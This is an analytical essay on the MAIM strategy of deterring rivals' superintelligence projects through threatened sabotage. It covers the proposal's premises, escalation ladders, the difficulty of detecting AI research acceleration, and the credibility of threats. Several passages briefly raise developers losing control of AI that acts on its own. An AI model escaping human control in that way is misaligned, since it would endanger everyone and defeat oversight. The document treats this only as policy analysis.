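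Models chose escalation less often in a much larger test. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to advise real states in 151 short scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. They recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. GPT-5.2 was in both studies, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. Jensen and colleagues asked for a single recommendation, whereas Payne's models had to keep playing after things went wrong.

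The models' advice was also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues put the same escalation question to a model five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may reflect the countries' real policies, and the study has no human answers for comparison. Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US–China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

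Limiting the answers a model can give may make it look more confrontational than it is. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject the listed answers and propose something else. When the listed answers were to cooperate with an arms control agreement or to refuse, the models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Kennedy and Khrushchev ended the Cuban missile crisis in much the same way, with an exchange, which isn't an option in a game where players can only swerve or hold course.

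## The case for mutual assured AI malfunction, premise by premise

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 because they wanted governments to think about a confrontation over AI before one arrived, rather than work out the terms of a retreat during the crisis, as Kennedy and Khrushchev had to. In the podcast interview *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), Hendrycks said that AI might soon become much more prominent, and that officials would then need a plan "lying around".

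### The plans it argued against

The most ambitious existing plan was an American "Manhattan Project" for AI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended one in November 2024 to reach AGI before anyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues object that China would not wait quietly for the United States to finish. The wartime project stayed hidden from the public, though not from Soviet spies. Hendrycks doubts that anyone could hide a modern one, because satellites would spot a trillion-dollar datacentre in the desert and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers vanished.

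Under a voluntary moratorium, developers would stop when their models showed dangerous abilities such as hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that armed forces want those abilities, and that without verification, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. A hands-off policy would spare companies from mandatory safety tests and lift controls on chip exports. Hendrycks and colleagues think this policy offers no protection against terrorists misusing AI or developers losing control of it.

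Their own strategy combines deterrence with efforts to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to strengthen American industry, particularly chipmaking. The deterrence part, mutual assured AI malfunction or MAIM, rests on six premises:

1. A rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it.
2. States will recognise this danger.
3. They can detect a project that is heading towards superintelligence.
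4. They can disable it.
5. They would rather disable it, with all the risks, than let it succeed.
6. Because every state knows this, none will try.

An argument with many premises can be weak even if each premise looks strong. If each of the six premises had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six were true would be only 53%.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) condenses the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, there is a 60% chance that China would respond with attacks that delay the American project by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance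 that all three claims hold. Delaney's version requires China to carry out attacks, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat will be convincing enough to make attacks unnecessary.

Other critics focus on the later premises. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that the two countries cannot reliably watch each other's projects. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accepts the basic picture of the rivalry but finds that the proposal does not meet the conditions for successful deterrence.

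### The escalation ladder and how to keep it stable

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses to a threatening project on an escalation ladder. Espionage is at the bottom, followed by covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and strikes on datacentres. Wider hostilities, which could involve targets unrelated to AI, are at the top. A state that climbed one rung at a time would give its rival several chances to stop. Hendrycks said in the interview that physical strikes would be "pretty needless", because less hostile methods could be enough.

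The paper recommends several measures to stop sabotage, or the threat of it, from turning into war:

- States would agree on the ladder in advance, so that neither mistakes a limited act for the start of a war.
- Companies would build datacentres far from cities, so that an attack would not kill civilians or cut off a city's electricity.
- States would not harden their AI projects against sabotage.
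- States would be open about what their large datacentres are doing and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that could check a site without passing on its secrets.
- Joint off-switches would let states shut down a dangerous project without attacking it.

Some of these have Cold War precedents. Remote siting resembles "city avoidance", the later nuclear policy of aiming at military bases instead of cities. As a precedent for openness, Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly over one another's territory. The United States and Russia have both since left it.

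Leaving datacentres exposed is the hardest measure to justify to governments, which have other reasons to protect them. *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) advises dispersing datacentres and treating them as critical infrastructure. Hendrycks and colleagues also want developers to guard model weights, the files that contain a trained model, as carefully as classified intelligence. Datacentres would therefore have to be secure against terrorists but still vulnerable to attack by a superpower.

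Hendrycks thinks that combination is achievable, because security strong enough to stop a superpower would take many years and cause American companies to lose much of their foreign talent. But each state would still gain by protecting its own projects while its rival's stayed vulnerable. An agreement not to harden facilities could itself become a prisoner's dilemma, and inspectors would have to check for hardened construction as well as chips.

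### Whether a rival's superintelligence threatens survival

The first premise is that a state that builds superintelligence either keeps control of it and can undermine its rivals' security, or loses control and endangers everyone. *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, sets out this dilemma. *Superintelligence Strategy* calls the controlled version "a direct threat to the survival of its peers". An objection to this premise has to address both possibilities.

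In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that any state would get far enough ahead to dominate the others. When they wrote, China was only about six months behind the United States, and progress had been fairly steady. They add that China could probably stay close by stealing American models, and that its nuclear forces might survive whatever the leader invented.

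*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, September 2025) replies that an intelligence recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed doing a decade's research in a year or even a month. In his interview, Hendrycks imagined 100,000 AI researchers, each working at 100 times human speed, at a company that then had about 200 human researchers. Research would probably speed up by far less than these figures imply, because experiments also need computing time.

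This argument does not require the lag to grow. At the tenfold speed-up used earlier, a constant seven-month lag would equal almost six years of research at the human pace, even if both countries had automated their research. If China could steal each American model within a month, the lead would equal only ten months of research at that pace.

Someone who evidently worked on *Superintelligence Strategy* replied to Wildeford and Delaney in the comments under their article. The commenter agrees that the gap between states is what matters, and that states would have less reason for sabotage if the gap were certain to stay small. The commenter also suggests that stealing a model is arguably sabotage, because it narrows the gap. But theft helps only if the builder keeps control of the model, since stealing a model that is dangerous in itself puts it in two places.

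Six years of research also does not immediately become six years' worth of weapons, as James Fearon argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. Even a brilliantly designed drone swarm needs factories, production lines and soldiers who know how to use it.

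Fearon mainly argues that AI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. To do so, AI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them. In a first strike, the attacker would have to find submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles at almost the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could rehearse, against an enemy using decoys and perhaps choosing its movements at random. A perfect missile shield would encourage the enemy to deliver its bombs some other way, such as smuggling them in. Fearon also reports a colleague's suggestion that the United States could keep its missile submarines in Lake Superior if they could no longer hide in the oceans.

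Fearon uses North Korea to show that wealth and population count for little against nuclear weapons. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a minuscule economy, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. By the same logic, an AI-driven economic boom would not let the United States conquer China. The two countries could still have a dangerous crisis, but the outcome would depend on how much nuclear risk each would accept, as in Powell's auction.

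This is a strong objection to the claim that superintelligence would let its owner destroy or conquer a nuclear power, but much of the dilemma remains. Fearon grants that AI might weaken existing deterrents before states adapted, and that the arms race to restore them could be dangerous. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own, so he does not address loss of control.

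A state can also lose a great deal without losing a war. Delaney counts China as nearly powerless if the Communist Party falls or the country stops being a great power. A China with a working nuclear deterrent but an obsolete economy and army might be in North Korea's position, safe from invasion but with little influence abroad. China's leaders would surely dread that, but they might not risk nuclear war to prevent it.

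### Whether governments will recognise the danger

A government will not threaten anyone over superintelligence if it does not believe in it. In March 2025, Hendrycks did not think China was considering sabotage in these terms. He said he was describing "where the world might be at later", once more officials had come to agree with what Schmidt calls the San Francisco school, the people who expect extremely powerful AI within years.

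Hendrycks and Khoja were more confident six months later. They argue that intelligence agencies will readily spy on a rival's AI, and that cyber commands will readily prepare attacks on its datacentres, because this is their job even when the stakes are low. That is a good reason to expect states to prepare for sabotage, but weaker evidence that a president would order it. Wildeford and Delaney point out that leaders would first need to be very sure of the danger, since most people regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a datacentre as outrageous.

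American progress could also take China by surprise if language models lead to superintelligence, which Delaney says influential people in China are more likely than Americans to doubt. The speed of that progress affects the first two premises in opposite ways. If AI improves very quickly, the leader is more likely to gain a decisive advantage, but its rivals have less time to notice. Slow improvement would give them plenty of time, but the leader might not gain an advantage worth fearing. Delaney expects something in between, a transition over months or years that China would probably see coming.

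Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks leaders' beliefs matter more than the real state of the technology. A government that wrongly thought its rival was about to disarm it might attack needlessly, while one that wrongly felt safe might do nothing. Mueller adds that Beijing could understand the stakes and still prefer to let American companies make the breakthroughs, then copy them and trust itself to put them to better use. China's alleged distillation of American models would fit that strategy, and a country copying those models has a reason to want the projects behind them to continue.

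Recognising the danger does not settle how a government should respond, either. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) attributes an all-out race to the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain a huge and lasting advantage. Trump seems to share this belief and wants America to win, while Xi's call for human control suggests some concern about the other half of the dilemma, loss of control. Neither leader is known to have said that a rival's project would justify sabotage.

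### Coercion or self-defence

Mueller and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Michael Mazarr call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this "mistakes self-defense for aggression". In their view, the state that seeks total dominance is the coercive one, and a rival that threatens to sabotage its project is trying to preserve a balance of power.

Both descriptions can be correct, because a threat meant to make a rival stop is coercive by definition, even when the state making it is defending itself. The harder question is whether the danger is close enough to justify force. The United Nations Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen. Hendrycks and Khoja call sabotage preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But a state training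 a powerful model is not about to launch an assault, so attacking the project would usually be preventive. Mueller notes that a preemptive war may be legal, but a preventive one usually is not. This objection is strongest at the top of the escalation ladder, since states already spy on and hack each other without treating it as war.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. But the idea became familiar only after the bombing of two cities and years of crises, and an intelligence recursion might allow much less time.

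A state's claim of self-defence is also less convincing if it is racing too. Delaney expects that the United States would probably escalate if China sabotaged American projects while expanding its own, but would be more willing to negotiate if China offered to limit its own development as well. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would rather start with mutual restraint than rely on threats of preventive war.

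Some Americans may not want a balance of power. Wildeford and Delaney observe that accepting MAIM would mean giving up a chance to use AI to make the world more liberal and democratic. China's leaders would see that hope as very similar to the danger in the first premise.

### How it differs from mutual assured destruction

Hendrycks says he chose the acronym MAIM largely to allude to MAD, and that the two differ in many ways. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and argue that AI sabotage lacks, or may lack, each of them.

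| Nuclear deterrence | AI sabotage |
|---|---|
| A nuclear launch is an obvious red line | AI improves gradually, with no obvious line |
| Each side can see an attack coming | A state may hide a project or misjudge its power |
| The victim knows who attacked | An attacker may be able to disguise itself |
| Forces for retaliation survive a first strike | Nobody knows what would survive an AI-enabled attack |
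| Retaliation is almost certain to succeed | Sabotage may fail, and the victim can rebuild |
| The weapons do not act on their own | Advanced AI might |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in these terms yet |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that several of these comparisons do not fit MAIM, because it does not depend on retaliation. A state would disrupt a project it saw as a threat, without waiting for an attack. They also say the risk of sabotage can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible.

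That reply removes some of the seven problems, but sabotage still has to work, and states still have to know when to use it. Attribution also matters more than Hendrycks and Khoja allow. They suggest that early, mild attacks can tell a rival that it has crossed a line, but the rival will find that message hard to understand if it doesn't know who sent it. Nuclear retaliation also remains possible. China could attack an American datacentre only if it thought its nuclear weapons would deter a devastating response, so MAIM depends on MAD.

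Sabotage could prevent the harm that the threatener fears, whereas nuclear retaliation cannot undo the attack it answers. Suppose Washington has started a project, and Beijing must either tolerate it or sabotage it. Toleration gives Beijing 30, the S in the chicken payoffs used so far. Let successful sabotage be worth 50, a little less than the 60 from mutual restraint, and war be worth 0. If sabotage is certain to work unless it leads to war, Beijing should choose it as long as it thinks the risk of war is below 40%. At 40%, the expected payoff from sabotage is 60% of 50, or 30, the same as from toleration.

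That limit depends heavily on the first premise:

| How Beijing sees an American superintelligence | S | Highest risk of war it would run to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A setback, because its nuclear deterrent survives | 45 | 10% |
| As bad as yielding in the earlier examples | 30 | 40% |
| The end of China as a great power | 10 | 80% |
| As bad as war | 0 | 100% |

Below the limit, Beijing would want to carry out its threat, so it needs neither a commitment tactic nor a reputation for madness. But above the limit it would rather not carry out the threat, which makes the threat hard to believe, as in any game of chicken.

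A second contest begins once an attack has happened or looks likely. Washington can stop the project or continue it and retaliate, and Beijing can stop its attacks or escalate. Each wants the other to give way first, and both fear a war. This contest is a game of chicken, and it is also brinkmanship because the escalation is gradual.

A tactic that wins at chicken could backfire under mutual assured AI malfunction. If Washington publicly made it impossible to stop its own project, a rival in ordinary chicken would yield, but a rival that preferred sabotage to defeat would conclude that warnings were useless and attack sooner. Waiting is also riskier for a saboteur than for a driver, who can swerve at the last moment. A state that waits too long to sabotage a project may find that it has already succeeded.

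### A description or a recommendation

Hendrycks and his co-authors have not always been clear about whether MAIM exists yet. *Superintelligence Strategy* says in its abstract that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt expect it to become the default as nations recognize the possibility. The commenter who defended the paper concedes that it could have been clearer. In the commenter's account, the paper makes the descriptive claim that states can already spy on and cripple each other's AI projects and would have reasons to do so, and it recommends keeping those projects vulnerable as technology changes.

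Deterrence requires somebody to hold back, which vulnerability alone does not ensure. American companies have openly pursued superintelligence since the paper appeared, and Meta hired Wang himself in June 2025 to lead its effort. No company is known to have slowed down for fear of Chinese sabotage. A reader of the Center for AI Safety newsletter passed on the journalist Robert Wright's argument that, on current projections, a rational adversary should already be sabotaging American programmes. The adversary's apparent restraint could mean that it does not believe in the danger, expects to keep up by spying, or thinks it still has time. The first two explanations would count against the claim that MAIM already exists, though none of the three would show that it is impossible.

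The recommendation could be sound even if the description is wrong. To judge it, Delaney compares three futures. In one, sabotage leads to a nuclear war. In another, it leads to a negotiated slowdown, which gives more time to make AI safe but leaves China with a share of the future. In the third, China does nothing and the United States builds superintelligence alone. People can reasonably differ on which risk to take, depending on how terrible they think a nuclear war would be, how likely they think AI is to go wrong without a pause, and how much they mind sharing the future with China.

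These preferences lead to opposite policies. Someone who favours MAIM would put datacentres in remote places, stop short of the strongest cybersecurity and try to make Beijing more worried about superintelligence. Someone who would prefer the United States to race would harden the datacentres, promise severe retaliation for any attack and try to convince Beijing that it has nothing to fear.

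## Whether a rival can see when to act

A state that means to sabotage a bid for superintelligence first has to recognise one, and it could strike a harmless project or overlook a dangerous one until it is too late. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold gives an example of each mistake in his AI Frontiers critique. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design that would let China reach superintelligence first.

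### How many alarms would be false

Trying to avoid one mistake tends to make the other more likely. Suppose an intelligence agency assesses a rival's AI projects 1,000 times, and in 20 of those cases the project is heading for superintelligence. The agency's source raises the alarm in 90% of the dangerous cases and 10% of the harmless ones. The table compares this source with two improved versions.

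| What triggers an alarm | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false | Dangerous cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One source, wrong in 10% of harmless cases | 18 | 98 | 84% | 2 |
| A better source, wrong in 1% of harmless cases | 18 | 10 | 35% | 2 |
| Two sources of the first kind that agree | 16 | 10 | 38% | 4 |

The first source is right nine times in ten, yet most of its alarms are false because harmless cases are so common. Waiting for a second source removes most of the false alarms but doubles the number of dangerous cases the agency misses. The second source helps only if its mistakes are independent of the first's, which is probably not true of two analysts studying satellite images of the same datacentre. False alarms are less of a problem if dangerous projects are common. If half the cases were dangerous, only 10% of the first source's alarms would be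 false, though the agency would still miss 50 dangerous cases.

How sure a state needs to be before it sabotages a rival's project depends on what it fears. Under the previous section's sabotage payoffs, Beijing gets 30 from tolerating an American superintelligence, 50 from successful sabotage and 0 from war. If sabotage carries a 10% risk of war, it is worth 45 on average. If tolerating a harmless project is worth 60, Beijing should sabotage only when it is more than 50% sure that the project is dangerous. An alarm from the first source would make it only 16% sure.

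But if Beijing thought an American superintelligence would be as bad as war, it should strike whenever it was more than 25% sure. At 25% confidence, three strikes in four would hit harmless projects. So the more strongly a government believes MAIM's first premise, that a rival's superintelligence threatens its survival, the more false alarms it should be willing to act on.

### What outsiders can and cannot measure

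Arnold mainly objects that states would watch the wrong things. Chips, computing power and datacentres are fairly easy to observe, but new algorithms, model architectures and ways of learning from data are much harder to see and may matter just as much. Arnold's example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025 after spending considerably less than American companies had on their leading models. Officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

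Disclosures by American companies in late 2026 support Arnold. Outsiders can roughly track how much computing a company buys. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. It is harder to tell how a company uses the computing it buys. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that public estimates of the computing used to train Claude models had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

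An analyst who judged projects by the size of their training runs could therefore overlook a leading model. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made a similar point about regulation, saying that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵. However, Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, not all, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. This caveat appears in the comments on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post that raises concerns about what the figures mean for treaties based on monitoring chips.

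Outsiders also cannot test a model that a company keeps to itself. Kaplan's charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. Within hours, another Chinese outlet, 机器之心, reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that the November model was well ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Beijing could hardly have missed this news, but Anthropic chose when to publish it.

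A rival can take months to learn that AI progress has sped up. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures for the pretraining loss of 13 models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since February than from 2022 to 2025. This does not mean that the models became useful seven times faster, but anyone who relied on published figures learned of the change about nine months after it began.

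The acceleration in AI progress surprised even the team at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. It became clear only with Anthropic's internal models included. Someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so public models are also becoming less informative.

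Espionage may reveal more about a rival's progress than company blogs do. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI laboratories as remarkably lax. Arnold agrees, but thinks spying is easier for China than for the United States, because China's closed political system and the close ties between its companies and the state make its laboratories harder to infiltrate. The United States can partly make up for this by studying the many models that Chinese companies release for anyone to download and test, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Those tests show what a company had at release, which may be well behind what it has now.

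A serious threat of sabotage could also reduce what outsiders see. OpenAI and Anthropic published their loss figures as part of a discussion about how companies might slow down. A company that thought such figures might provoke a cyberattack would have good reason to stop publishing them. Arnold adds that a state might spread false information to look less advanced than it is, and that a spy sent to monitor a project can also steal its secrets. The victim would struggle to tell whether the spy had come to monitor or to steal.

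Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, and that MAIM did not create them. They are right that a frightened government might lash out even if no one had proposed a doctrine of sabotage. But the quality of governments' intelligence matters more when a policy relies on them acting on what they see. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM also includes measures to improve that intelligence, such as inspections.

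### Whether the warning would come in time

A correct alarm is useful only if it comes early enough to act on. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) say that a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and has enough capacity to sabotage them. Each side must also be able to detect and respond to dangerous development within the other's "breakout time", which is how long a state needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI.

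When they wrote, Barnett and Scher thought visibility and the potential for sabotage were both probably high, because training a frontier model took many thousands of advanced chips. They warned that rivals might later get no early warning, if a state could reach a dangerous capability with a little extra training on an existing model. Breakout could also be very quick, even with limited computing power, once a state had AI that could automate AI research.

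Hendrycks and his co-authors propose the intelligence recursion as a red line. David Abecassis, who wrote MIRI's critique of MAIM, objects that waiting for fully automated research is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". He notes that some people expect a recursion to move too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja take this to mean days to weeks, and answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

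That difference could decide whether MAIM works. Suppose a rival needs three months to notice a recursion, one to decide what to do and two to carry out an effective attack. It would have six months to spare if the recursion took a year, but would be far too late if it took three weeks. With a nine-month delay in noticing, like the one in OpenAI's published figures, even a year would be only just enough.

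Evidence from 2026 narrowly favours Hendrycks and Khoja on speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That is months rather than days, but the year starts from the present, when people still direct most of the research. The fully autonomous stage would take up only the last part of it.

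Abecassis would prefer an earlier red line, but finds it hard to base one on what models can do. A model built to be good at programming will probably also be good at AI research, so a ban on progress in one would restrict the other. Developers cannot reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and they can improve it after training by giving it better tools. A foreign government would have to judge these capabilities from abroad.

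Inspections could help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to respond to something it cannot see, and it needs inspections to see it. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that transparency would let states enforce earlier and more precise lines. That is plausible, but it does not explain how a state would get the first inspection. A first inspection could still happen if both governments wanted inspections for their own reasons.

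Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that deterrence does not need precise thresholds. American generals have indicated that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet rivals seem unwilling to test the threshold. Laws also constrain people with vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a threshold, but they think governments could start with a rough one and make it more precise by discussing specific developments. The United States and China could hold these discussions in the AI dialogue they agreed on in September 2026.

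The cyberattack example does not carry over well to AI research. If an attack blacked out half of the United States, everyone would know that something terrible had happened and would be unsure only about the response. With AI research, a rival may not know whether anything has happened. Vagueness can still make a cautious government stay well back from the line, but it is less likely to restrain a company that is competing with several others and believes its latest improvement is too small to matter.

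### Whether a sharp line remains

In 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described a recursion as "distinct from current AI-assisted AI R&D", a distinction that was clearer then than it is now. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in September 2026. Anthropic released the figure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, on the grounds that the public cannot see what happens inside those labs. Different parts of research are also likely to become autonomous at different times, because coding agents are much better at some parts than others, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which describes a "jagged frontier".

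Abecassis worries that this gradual progress allows what strategists call salami slicing, in which a state advances in steps too small to justify a response. Anthropic's experience with its own red line shows that it can be hard to tell when a step has crossed one. Its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

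In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Anthropic was less certain in a private version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

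METR had far better access to Anthropic than any foreign government could expect to get openly. Its staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analysed the benchmarks. The assessors say in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence Anthropic would not let them publish had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic then told investors that it "may imminently meet" the dramatic acceleration threshold, while Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks it already has.

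Much of the danger could come before full autonomy, which might seem easier to recognise than a doubling of speed. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. For example, if AI does a share s of the work in almost no time and people do the rest at their old pace, research becomes 1/(1 − s) times as fast.

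| Share of research done by AI | Speed of research |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

At 90% automation, research would already have reached the tenfold pace used in earlier examples without anyone crossing the red line. Real gains would be smaller because experiments take time. The formula also partly supports the red line, since the last few per cent of automation bring by far the largest gains. But outsiders would find that last stage especially hard to judge. A laboratory could keep a few people to approve each step, and a spy might not be able to tell whether they were making decisions or just signing forms.

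Abecassis would instead draw the line at advanced chip production or large concentrations of computing power. Those are much easier to see, but most large datacentres serve ordinary customers, so the line would forbid a great deal of harmless activity. Abecassis accepts that it would delay some of AI's benefits. Given Anthropic's figures, a line based on computing power would also have to move down as algorithms improve.

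Governments could instead limit how much computing companies devote to making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen think thorough audits could measure this to within about 6%, if companies kept detailed records and let auditors in (*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, 2026). Westover and Sheffield acknowledge that the boundaries of such work are fuzzy and would rather count too much than too little (*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, 2026). Overcounting is sensible when a mistake means a company loses some computing time, but much less so when it could lead to an attack.

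This leaves no sharp threshold that a rival could reliably observe from outside. States could still increase pressure gradually as a project advances, as the escalation ladder allows, because milder actions need less certainty. With the payoffs used above, Beijing would need to be more than 35% sure that a project was dangerous before it chose sabotage with a 1% risk of war, and more than 83% sure if the risk was 30%. This assumes that the milder sabotage would work equally well. Gradual pressure also assumes that evidence builds up slowly enough for a state to escalate one step at a time. A government that became sure only in the last weeks of a recursion would have to start near the top of the ladder.

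## Whether the threat of sabotage is credible and would deter

A state that spots a rival's bid for superintelligence in time may still be unable to stop it with threats. The rival may think the bid is worth the risk of sabotage, or may not believe the sabotage will come. The checklist for deterrence in *Refining MAIM*, by David Abecassis of MIRI, treats these as separate problems. The threatened harm must outweigh what the rival hopes to gain, and the state making the threat must have both the capability and the will to carry it out.

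### What a racer has to lose

Let W be a state's payoff from a successful race, L its payoff if a rival sabotages the project, and R its payoff from holding back. If s is the chance of effective sabotage, racing is worth (1 − s)W + sL on average. The threat deters the state if this is less than R, which means

s > (W − R)/(W − L).

The table uses a new illustrative scale, on which a successful race is worth 100 and holding back is worth 40.

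| What sabotage does to the racer | L | Chance of effective sabotage needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it where it would have been if it had held back | 40 | 100% |
| Also wastes some of what it spent | 30 | 86% |
| Comes with wider punishment, such as attacks on its economy | −60 | 38% |

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised this problem in "Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage", a RAND commentary of March 2025. They argued that halting a programme would entail "essentially the same costs" as suffering an attack, because the state loses the programme either way. L is then close to R, as in the first two rows, so a state might as well race and hope the sabotage fails.

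An 86% chance is hard to reach, because the rival has to notice the project, decide to attack it and then do enough damage. If each step has a 90% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, s is only 73%. Each would need a 95% chance for s to reach 86%.

The objection is weaker if the state threatening sabotage also offers to halt its own programme. The threatened state would still lose its programme by halting, but it would no longer face the danger from its rival's. If that raised R from 40 to 70, a 43% chance of effective sabotage would be enough to deter it.

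Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. Repeated attacks would slow the project, and protecting it would take money and time away from research. A state that fortified its datacentres and refused to negotiate would also reveal its intentions, which would help its rivals justify stronger action.

Slowing a racer could matter a great deal when leads are short. A six-month delay, the least that Delaney counts as successful sabotage, would wipe out most of a lead of seven or eight months. The cost of protection does less to deter racing. A racer will pay it only if protection improves its prospects, so having the option can make racing more attractive but never less. With the numbers in the second row, a racer would spend 15 on protection only if this cut the chance of effective sabotage by more than 21 percentage points. Fortifying datacentres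 is also an ambiguous sign of hostile intent, since companies have to protect them from thieves and terrorists too.

Hendrycks and Khoja make a better point when they suggest aiming the threat at the riskiest methods, such as an intelligence recursion. A state could then choose a slower, safer method instead of racing at full speed or holding back. If that method is worth 65 and provokes no attack, a 50% chance of effective sabotage would be enough to deter a recursion, but not to make the state give up on superintelligence.

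### Why states might attack instead of making a deal

A state gains by carrying out its threat if the loss it would avert, times the chance of averting it, exceeds the harm from war times the chance of war. But war destroys things the two sides could have shared, so some agreement should usually leave both better off. James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) explains why states sometimes fail to reach one. One reason is the commitment problem, in which a state cannot convincingly promise to keep an agreement once it has become stronger. Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) shows how a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war even if both sides know everything about each other.

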